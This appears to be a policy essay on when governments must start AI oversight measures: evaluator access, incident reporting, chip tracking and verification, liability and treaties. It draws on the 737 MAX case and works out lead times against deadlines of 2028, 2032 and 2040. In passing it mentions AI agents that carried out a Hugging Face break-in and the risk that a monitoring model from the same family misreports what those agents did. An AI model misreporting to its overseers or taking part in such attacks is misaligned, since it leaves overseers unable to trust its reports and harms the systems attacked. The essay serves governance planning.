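Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The comparison is too favorable to Anthropic, because a bank can't ask its examiners to leave. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few people, some of them have close social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority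 it grants. He wrote a month before the October terms, which give METR more freedom to publish than he might have expected but don't resolve his objection about revocation.

Non-profit investigators can also depend on AI companies financially. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 worth of AI, which OpenAI provided free, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. A non-profit could not afford many investigations if it had to pay for the AI itself.

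A law could end evaluators' dependence on developers' goodwill by requiring developers to give them access, as Amodei now proposes. But regulators with legal access may still fail to act on what they find. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that they had not pressed the bank hard enough to fix the problems.

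### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is the main warning against handing a regulator's work to private staff. The FAA has long authorised employees of aircraft makers to certify parts of their own designs, because it could never employ enough engineers to check everything. By November 2016 it had delegated about 87% of the certification plans for the MAX to Boeing. About 45 FAA staff oversaw the roughly 1,500 Boeing employees who did this work.

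Boeing had added software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor. Late in development, it made the software more powerful but did not properly inform the FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn. A faulty reading triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and again on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and 346 people died. A congressional investigation later published a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents with delegated authority reported possible undue pressure.

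The MAX crashes are evidence that delegation becomes dangerous when the regulator no longer knows enough to choose what to check itself. Delegation alone doesn't explain them, since the FAA had relied on it for decades while flying became far safer. Major American airlines went from February 2009 to April 2018 without an accident that killed a passenger. Licensed evaluators employed by separate firms would be more independent than Boeing's engineers were, but a government would still need its own experts to supervise them. The AI Office's safety unit has about as many people as the FAA had overseeing Boeing.

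In the MAX case, the company also told its overseers less than it knew. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that developers could do the same with compulsory risk reports. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps another of its own. Having two frameworks is not deception, but an auditor who sees only the one written for SB 53 may learn little about how the company makes decisions.

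### AI tools for regulators

If AI speeds up the work of developers, it might also speed up the work of regulators. Few regulators have published measured results, and the best evidence is about choosing where to inspect. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates from past records that OSHA could have prevented more than twice as many serious injuries by using a statistical model to choose which workplaces to visit. In Chicago, a test on two months of restaurant inspections in 2014 found that such a model would have led inspectors to critical violations about a week sooner. Both studies compared a model's choices with what inspectors actually did, and neither tool resembles a modern chatbot.

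Newer tools have attracted bigger claims, but their effects have been measured less. In June 2025 the FDA gave its staff a language model called Elsa to summarise documents and help with reviews. The agency had publicised a scientist's remark that AI did in minutes what used to take three days. In July, employees told CNN that Elsa sometimes invented studies. A reviewer who has to check every reference may save little time, and the scientist's remark does not show whether the FDA now approves drugs any sooner.

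The clearest example in AI oversight is METR's Hugging Face investigation, where METR used a model from the same family as the agents that carried out the attack. The model might share the agents' blind spots or misreport what they did. An AI regulator would want to use models from several developers and have people check a sample of the results.

Even excellent AI tools would speed up only part of the work of writing a standard. Suppose that staff analysis takes up a third of OSHA's average of 93 months per standard, and that AI makes it three times as fast. The average standard would still take about 72 months, because AI would not shorten the consultation periods or the wait for the White House.

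### Legislation, courts and trust

Legislation is the hardest of these steps to speed up, because most of the delay comes from disagreement. In the US Senate, 60 of the 100 members must usually agree before a bill can come to a vote. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably reach 60, but that one strong enough to matter would struggle to survive a veto. He expects more support for narrower measures such as incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Passing these measures separately might give a regulator some powers sooner, but the contested ones would wait at least as long as before.

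Lawmakers can't control how quickly courts rule. Nobody will know how much protection an SB 813 audit gives a developer until judges have decided some cases. The Supreme Court has also made it riskier to write a broad law and leave the details to an agency, because since 2024 judges have had to interpret unclear statutes themselves instead of deferring to the agency's reasonable reading. A broad AI law might survive changes in the technology better than a precise one, but it might also spend longer in litigation.

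Public trust can even fall when officials hurry. The share of Americans who told the Pew Research Center that they would take a COVID-19 vaccine dropped from 72% in May 2020 to 51% in September, before any of the large trials had reported. The trials were sound, but many people disliked the speed. According to Wiblin, four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. But even with public support for rules, a new regulator would still have to earn confidence in its decisions. The FAA had enjoyed such confidence for decades before the MAX crashes. It cleared the redesigned aircraft to fly in November 2020, but European regulators insisted on their own review, and Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on the MAX again until January 2023.

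## When must each kind of intervention begin?

Since nobody knows when the windows will close, a government can subtract each intervention's lead time from several possible deadlines and look for work that makes sense under all of them. Suppose the window closes in December 2028, December 2032 or December 2040, which are two, six and fourteen years after December 2026. The first date fits forecasts that AI will automate AI research in 2027, and the last fits the view that AI will change society over decades.

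### Working backwards

Most of these lead times are judgements, because governments have few precedents for most of the interventions. Britain had AI specialists within five months, while the EU's AI Office took two years to reach 145 staff. California's first duties to report AI incidents came 23 months after the first bill, and another legislature could copy them faster. The EU took just over five years from proposing the AI Act to gaining the power to demand access to a model. A parliament with a firm majority might pass a short bill on access in a year. A power to block release or training probably takes about a year longer, because officials also need tests that will stand up in court.

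Liability law does not fully deter companies until courts have applied it. The EU proposed extending its product liability rules to software in September 2022 and gave member countries until December 2026 to comply. Injured people then have to sue, and insurers need a record of claims before they can price the risk well. Income support can be much quicker. Britain's pandemic scheme for paying the wages of idle workers opened a month after ministers announced it, because the tax office already held payroll records. Universal Credit, a new benefit that replaced six older ones, took two and a half years to reach its first claimants.

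For international agreements, the range runs from the ozone treaties, whose limits took effect nearly four years after the first convention, to comprehensive nuclear inspections, which took about 25 years.

Governments could check how others use AI chips by adding secure monitoring devices to existing chips or by introducing new chips with better security. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that adding the devices would take one to three years and introducing new chips two to five. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a longer estimate for new chips that adds up to five and a half to eight years.

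| Intervention | Lead time | Basis | What must exist first | Pace that closes the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation staff | 6 months to 2 years | Judgement | A budget and flexible hiring rules | Release and internal deployment |
| Incident reporting | 1 to 2 years | Judgement | A law, and people to read the reports | Release and internal deployment |
| Chip tracking by inspectors | A few days to 2 years | Published estimate for the short end | Permission to enter data centres | Capability |
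| Income support | 1 month to 3 years | Judgement | Payroll or benefit records, and money | Adoption |
| Monitoring devices on existing chips | 1 to 3 years | Published estimate | A record of where the chips are | Capability |
| Legal access to models | 1 to 5 years | Judgement | A law, and staff able to use it | Internal deployment |
| Power to block release or training | 2 to 6 years | Judgement | Access, staff and reliable tests | Release and internal deployment |
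| New chips with built-in checks | 2 to 8 years | Published estimates | A secure design that chipmakers will adopt | Capability |
| Liability and insurance | 4 to 8 years | Judgement | A law, court rulings and claims data | Adoption |
| International agreement | 4 to 25 years | Judgement from earlier treaties | Political consent and a way to check compliance | Capability and internal deployment |

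The next table gives the latest possible start dates. In each cell, the first date is based on the longest lead time and the second on the shortest. A year on its own means the end of that year.

| Intervention | Window ends 2028 | Window ends 2032 | Window ends 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation staff | 2026 to mid-2028 | 2030 to mid-2032 | 2038 to mid-2040 |
| Incident reporting | 2026 to 2027 | 2030 to 2031 | 2038 to 2039 |
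| Chip tracking by inspectors | 2026 to 2028 | 2030 to 2032 | 2038 to 2040 |
| Income support | 2025 to late 2028 | 2029 to late 2032 | 2037 to late 2040 |
| Monitoring devices on existing chips | 2025 to 2027 | 2029 to 2031 | 2037 to 2039 |
| Legal access to models | 2023 to 2027 | 2027 to 2031 | 2035 to 2039 |
| Power to block release or training | 2022 to 2026 | 2026 to 2030 | 2034 to 2038 |
| New chips with built-in checks | 2020 to 2026 | 2024 to 2030 | 2032 to 2038 |
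| Liability and insurance | 2020 to 2024 | 2024 to 2028 | 2032 to 2036 |
| International agreement | 2003 to 2024 | 2007 to 2028 | 2015 to 2036 |

If the window ends in 2028, liability law and an international agreement are already two years late, even at their fastest. A blocking power and new chips would be ready only if work on them began this month and went as fast as possible. Evaluation staff, incident reporting and chip tracking are the safest to begin, because if a government starts now, they would be ready under all three dates even at their slowest. Legal access, monitoring devices and income support could also be ready under all three, but to meet the 2028 date they would have to take less time than their slowest estimates.

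Every kind of intervention could still meet a 2032 deadline, but a slow treaty, slow court cases or slow chip development would miss it. Only a treaty that took as long as nuclear inspections did would miss a 2040 deadline.

These dates apply to a government that starts from nothing. The EU already has access and blocking powers, so most of its remaining lead time would go to hiring people and building tests. Each date also covers one intervention on its own, although a power to block a model is of little use without access and staff. At the fastest pace, putting staff, access and blocking powers in place would take three and a half years in sequence or two years in parallel. To meet a 2028 deadline, a government would have to work on all three at once.

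### Finding the chips and checking what they do

If two governments agree not to train models above a certain size, each needs to know where the other's AI chips are and what they are computing. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start tracking the chips' location immediately, by visiting data centres, counting chips and putting up cameras to check that none leave. Verifying what the chips are computing is harder, because an operator can disguise forbidden training as permitted work.

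One promising solution is to seal each AI chip and a small secure processor in a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, which inspectors could compare with the work the operator had declared. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to chips already in use.

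The two estimates for new chips differ partly on how long the old chips would matter. Scher and Thiergart's estimate of two to five years includes the time for new chips to fill the data centres. The estimate that Ansari cites allows 18 months to four years for development and four more for the chips to spread widely enough. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the computing power available for running AI grows very roughly 2.5-fold a year. If total computing power grew at that rate and every added chip were secure, the old chips would supply 16% of the total after two years and about 3% after four. The shorter estimate therefore looks reasonable for ordinary regulation, but a government that wanted to cheat would use the remaining old chips.

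Old chips also become more useful as training methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling by about two-thirds each year, the rate Scher and Thiergart cite, a training run that needs 100,000 chips at the end of 2026 would need about 11,000 at the end of 2028 and fewer than 140 at the end of 2032. The trend may well not last that long, but inspectors who begin late will still have to watch much smaller data centres. A determined government could also spread a run over 20 sites with 5,000 chips each, and could probably afford the extra cost.

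Scher and Thiergart therefore want governments to start tracking chips before any agreement exists. A country that keeps no record of who bought its chips in 2026 may be unable to find them all in 2030. They want two other slow jobs to start that early too: securing model weights against theft by the most capable governments, and building data centres that rival countries both trust, where inspectors could re-run a sample of the declared work.

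Ansari reviewed 20 proposed mechanisms and found that those most needed for treaties are the least developed. Those ready now, such as billing records and electricity meters, mostly rely on cooperation. Software can recognise AI training from a data centre's power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to hide it. Ansari adds that hardware controls are practical only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. Developing the controls may take about as long as that concentration lasts, so governments that wait for a treaty before paying for the research could lose the option.

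Some checks need no new hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to verify compliance. One uses features built into chips, and two use devices attached to them. The other three (whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work) could provide some assurance with little preparation. How much these three would catch depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. If the window ends in 2028, governments would have to rely mainly on these three methods and on counting chips. They could probably discover a huge secret data centre this way, but would have much weaker evidence of what a declared one was computing.

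A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), sets a far faster timetable. By the tenth day, authorities would have found and begun monitoring every group of chips more powerful than 1,000 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips. They would trace server sales, interview people who build data centres, and inspect suspicious sites. International inspectors would check whether heavy users of electricity, such as aluminium smelters, were hiding data centres. Nobody has tried anything like this, and ten days seems believable only for countries that had already been tracking their chips for years.

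### Getting countries to agree

Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors with enough access can often do without the missing technology. But access may be the hardest thing to get. Chatham House argues that China cannot accept outsiders examining confidential model weights and training processes, while the United States sees no reason to limit its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home. An agreement to count chips would avoid part of this problem, because inspectors can count chips without seeing a model. Checking what the chips do while keeping the models secret would require hardware that takes years to develop.

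European experts had low expectations of global institutions even before the incidents of 2026. For *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) surveyed 29 policymakers, researchers and others through two rounds of questionnaires in mid-2024. Their method, a "Policy Delphi", brings out disagreements among experts instead of pushing them towards a consensus. In the first round, 86% wanted strong global institutions for AI by the end of the decade, but only 28% thought them likely. Most (81%) expected AI to develop too fast over the next ten years for governments to keep up.

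These percentages come from about 22 people, so the 28% is roughly six experts. Only two respondents were from industry, and the experts answered before the United States and China announced talks on AI. The survey is better evidence of what informed Europeans expected than of what will happen. For a government making a schedule, the more useful finding may be that, in the second round, the experts thought money and staff for enforcement would do more to keep the EU's AI Act effective than a technology-neutral definition of AI or the Act's risk categories.

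An agreement may also have a limited life. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier development between a leading country and a follower. Chips keep improving and accumulating during the pause, so a country that secretly broke the agreement could catch up with the frozen frontier more quickly each month. The other side would have less time to respond and would need closer, more expensive monitoring to deter cheating. In Gan's example, cooperation is worthwhile for both countries until month 18.9. If both also do safety research that the other can verify, it lasts until month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8.

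Those months are illustrative, but they can be compared with the lead times for hardware. Countries could begin a pause with inspectors and develop monitoring devices while it lasted. The devices would arrive before all of Gan's limits if they took a year to develop, but too late for any of them if they took three. Research done before an agreement could therefore determine whether the agreement survives.

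Belfield suggests phasing in controls on advanced chips. Countries would first give each chip a unique number and enter it in a registry, then use random audits to track chips from owner to owner, and only later require security features inside the chips. Each step is useful even if the next is never taken, and countries could start the registry under domestic law.

### What can governments leave until later?

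Starting early can also be a mistake. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Toby Ord, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, compared people planning for a distant danger to someone nearsighted, because they can't see its shape. They may spend years on the wrong risk or on a solution that later tools would have made easy. He thought specific research done immediately might have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later.

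Other kinds of work are more valuable early. Correcting a wrong course does more good the sooner it happens. People who learn a skill early can use it for longer, and early recruits can bring in others. Ord's last reason, which he calls "serial depth", is that some work has to be done in stages, as builders have to finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next.

Applied to AI regulation, Ord's reasoning favours hiring and training people early and writing detailed rules late, much as Winter and Bullock recommend. It also favours starting early on chips and treaties, because they involve many stages that must happen in sequence. Ord was least certain about this factor, which he called serial depth, since the business examples he knew took a couple of years at most. Chip verification may take up to eight years and nuclear inspections took about 25, so he probably gave serial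 depth too little weight for these interventions.

Ord was also writing when experts in one survey gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by about 2040. With 25 years to prepare, it made sense to spend the first ten mostly on building resources. A government worried about 2028 cannot do this, and has to accept that some of its direct work will turn out to be misdirected.

MacAskill and Moorhouse, who think AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, consider a newer reason to wait. A sceptic might argue that the same AI could solve the problems this progress causes, so for now people should work only on making AI do what they intend. They accept this argument for some work. A chemist searching by hand for new drugs today may achieve little if AI makes the search far faster in a few years. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think most preparation for nanotechnology can wait.

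But AI can't help with a problem that arrives before it is good enough to do so. If a small group used moderately capable AI to seize a government, it would then control any better AI that came later. Some decisions, such as those on autonomous weapons, also have to come early because they set precedents. New institutions and treaties take years, and advanced AI might not speed them up much, because people still have to negotiate, vote and learn. Heads of government and chief executives also usually stay in office for years, so the leaders in charge when the most powerful AI arrives may be ones voters and boards chose long before.

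MacAskill and Moorhouse's most original point is that rivals have a reason to agree to share power before anyone knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future power and resources to a 20% chance of having all of it. They could agree to share now, but once one of them had won, it would have no reason to. The argument is weaker if one government believes it has, say, an 80% chance of winning, because it would give up more by sharing. It may also doubt that its rival would keep the promise.

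By this standard, AI could probably take over some of the work in the schedule. It might help engineers design a secure chip or help officials draft technical standards and tests. It would do less to speed up the factories that have to make the chips, and it couldn't recreate sales records that nobody kept or consent to an inspection on a country's behalf. Much of a treaty's lead time, and most of a statute's, therefore goes to work that governments can't put off in the hope of better AI.

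How soon AI can help governments also depends on preparation. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that officials in sensitive posts in Britain and the United States often could not easily use the most powerful models available to the public. Governments could begin preparing now by changing their purchasing rules, arranging confidentiality with developers and training staff. This costs much less than creating a new agency and would be worth doing for any of the three dates.

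### When the date has already passed

Most windows for intervention close gradually, so an intervention that arrives late often loses only part of its value. Someone who treats the last start date as final may give up on useful work.

A simple calculation can show how much a late rule is still worth, rather than only whether it is in time. Suppose a rule would prevent £100 million of harm if it were ready on time, and each year of delay halves that benefit. Two years late, it would still prevent £25 million of harm, so it would be worth having if it cost less than that.

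Some interventions lose their value much faster than others when they are delayed. Someone who lost her job in 2029 still needs money in 2031, so late income support keeps most of its value for the future, although it can't undo an eviction. A late power to block releases can still apply to the next model. If people have permanently lost control of an AI system, a power to stop its training has no value.

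Some interventions also begin to work before they are finished. A company that expects to be liable may become more careful before any court has ruled, and a chip registry helps with export controls even if no treaty follows. Liability law therefore has a better chance of helping by 2028 than its dates suggest. The dates are still useful for setting priorities, because a government with 50 specialists can't do everything. If it assigns 40 of them to a treaty that will come too late, it may also not have incident reporting ready on time.

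### Preparing for more than one deadline

If governments instead planned only for the earliest date, they would pay for emergency measures and neglect institutions that take a long time to build. They would badly need those institutions if the window stayed open until 2032 or 2040.

Ord, in *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), recommends planning for the whole range of plausible dates. His own median for AI that transforms the world is 2038, with an 80% chance that it comes between three and 100 years from the time of writing. He warns ministers against picking whichever credible date they find convenient. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He also thinks it is a mistake to wait for certainty, which probably won't come until the events have begun.

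Suppose the window has a 20% chance of ending in 2028, a 40% chance of ending in 2032 and a 40% chance of ending in 2040. A one-year project is certain to finish in time if it starts now, and has an 80% chance if it starts two years later. A five-year project has an 80% chance if it starts now, but only 40% if it starts two years later, because it would then finish after 2032. The delay therefore reduces the five-year project's chance by twice as much. An eight-year project has a 40% chance whether it starts now or two years later, because it would finish in time only if the window ends in 2040.

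So a slow project can be more urgent than a quick one. In this example, delay would do the most damage to the five-year project, even though it can't be ready by 2028. This result depends on the invented probabilities. If the 2028 deadline had a 60% chance and the other two had 20% each, the same delay would do more damage to the quick project.

There is good reason to give the early date somewhat more weight than its probability alone would justify. Ord credits the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt with the point that if a danger comes early, few people will have worked on it, so each extra person makes more difference. Ord thinks governments and the wider world do too little to prepare for early dates, but he suspects that specialists in AI risk may undervalue projects that take five years or more. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a five-year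 project keeps about 80% of the value it would have with no deadline.

Slow projects also have to remain useful as circumstances change. Ord observes that by 2035 the leading AI companies may be different, and export controls may have pushed China into building a strong chip industry of its own. A verification scheme that depended on a few of today's chipmakers could then fail, while trained inspectors and an agreed way of settling disputes would probably still help.

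Governments should also be careful how they justify the spending. If ministers tell legislators that everything must be ready by 2028 and that year passes without a disaster, legislators may decide the warning was false and cut the budget. The slow projects would then lose their funding four years before the second deadline.
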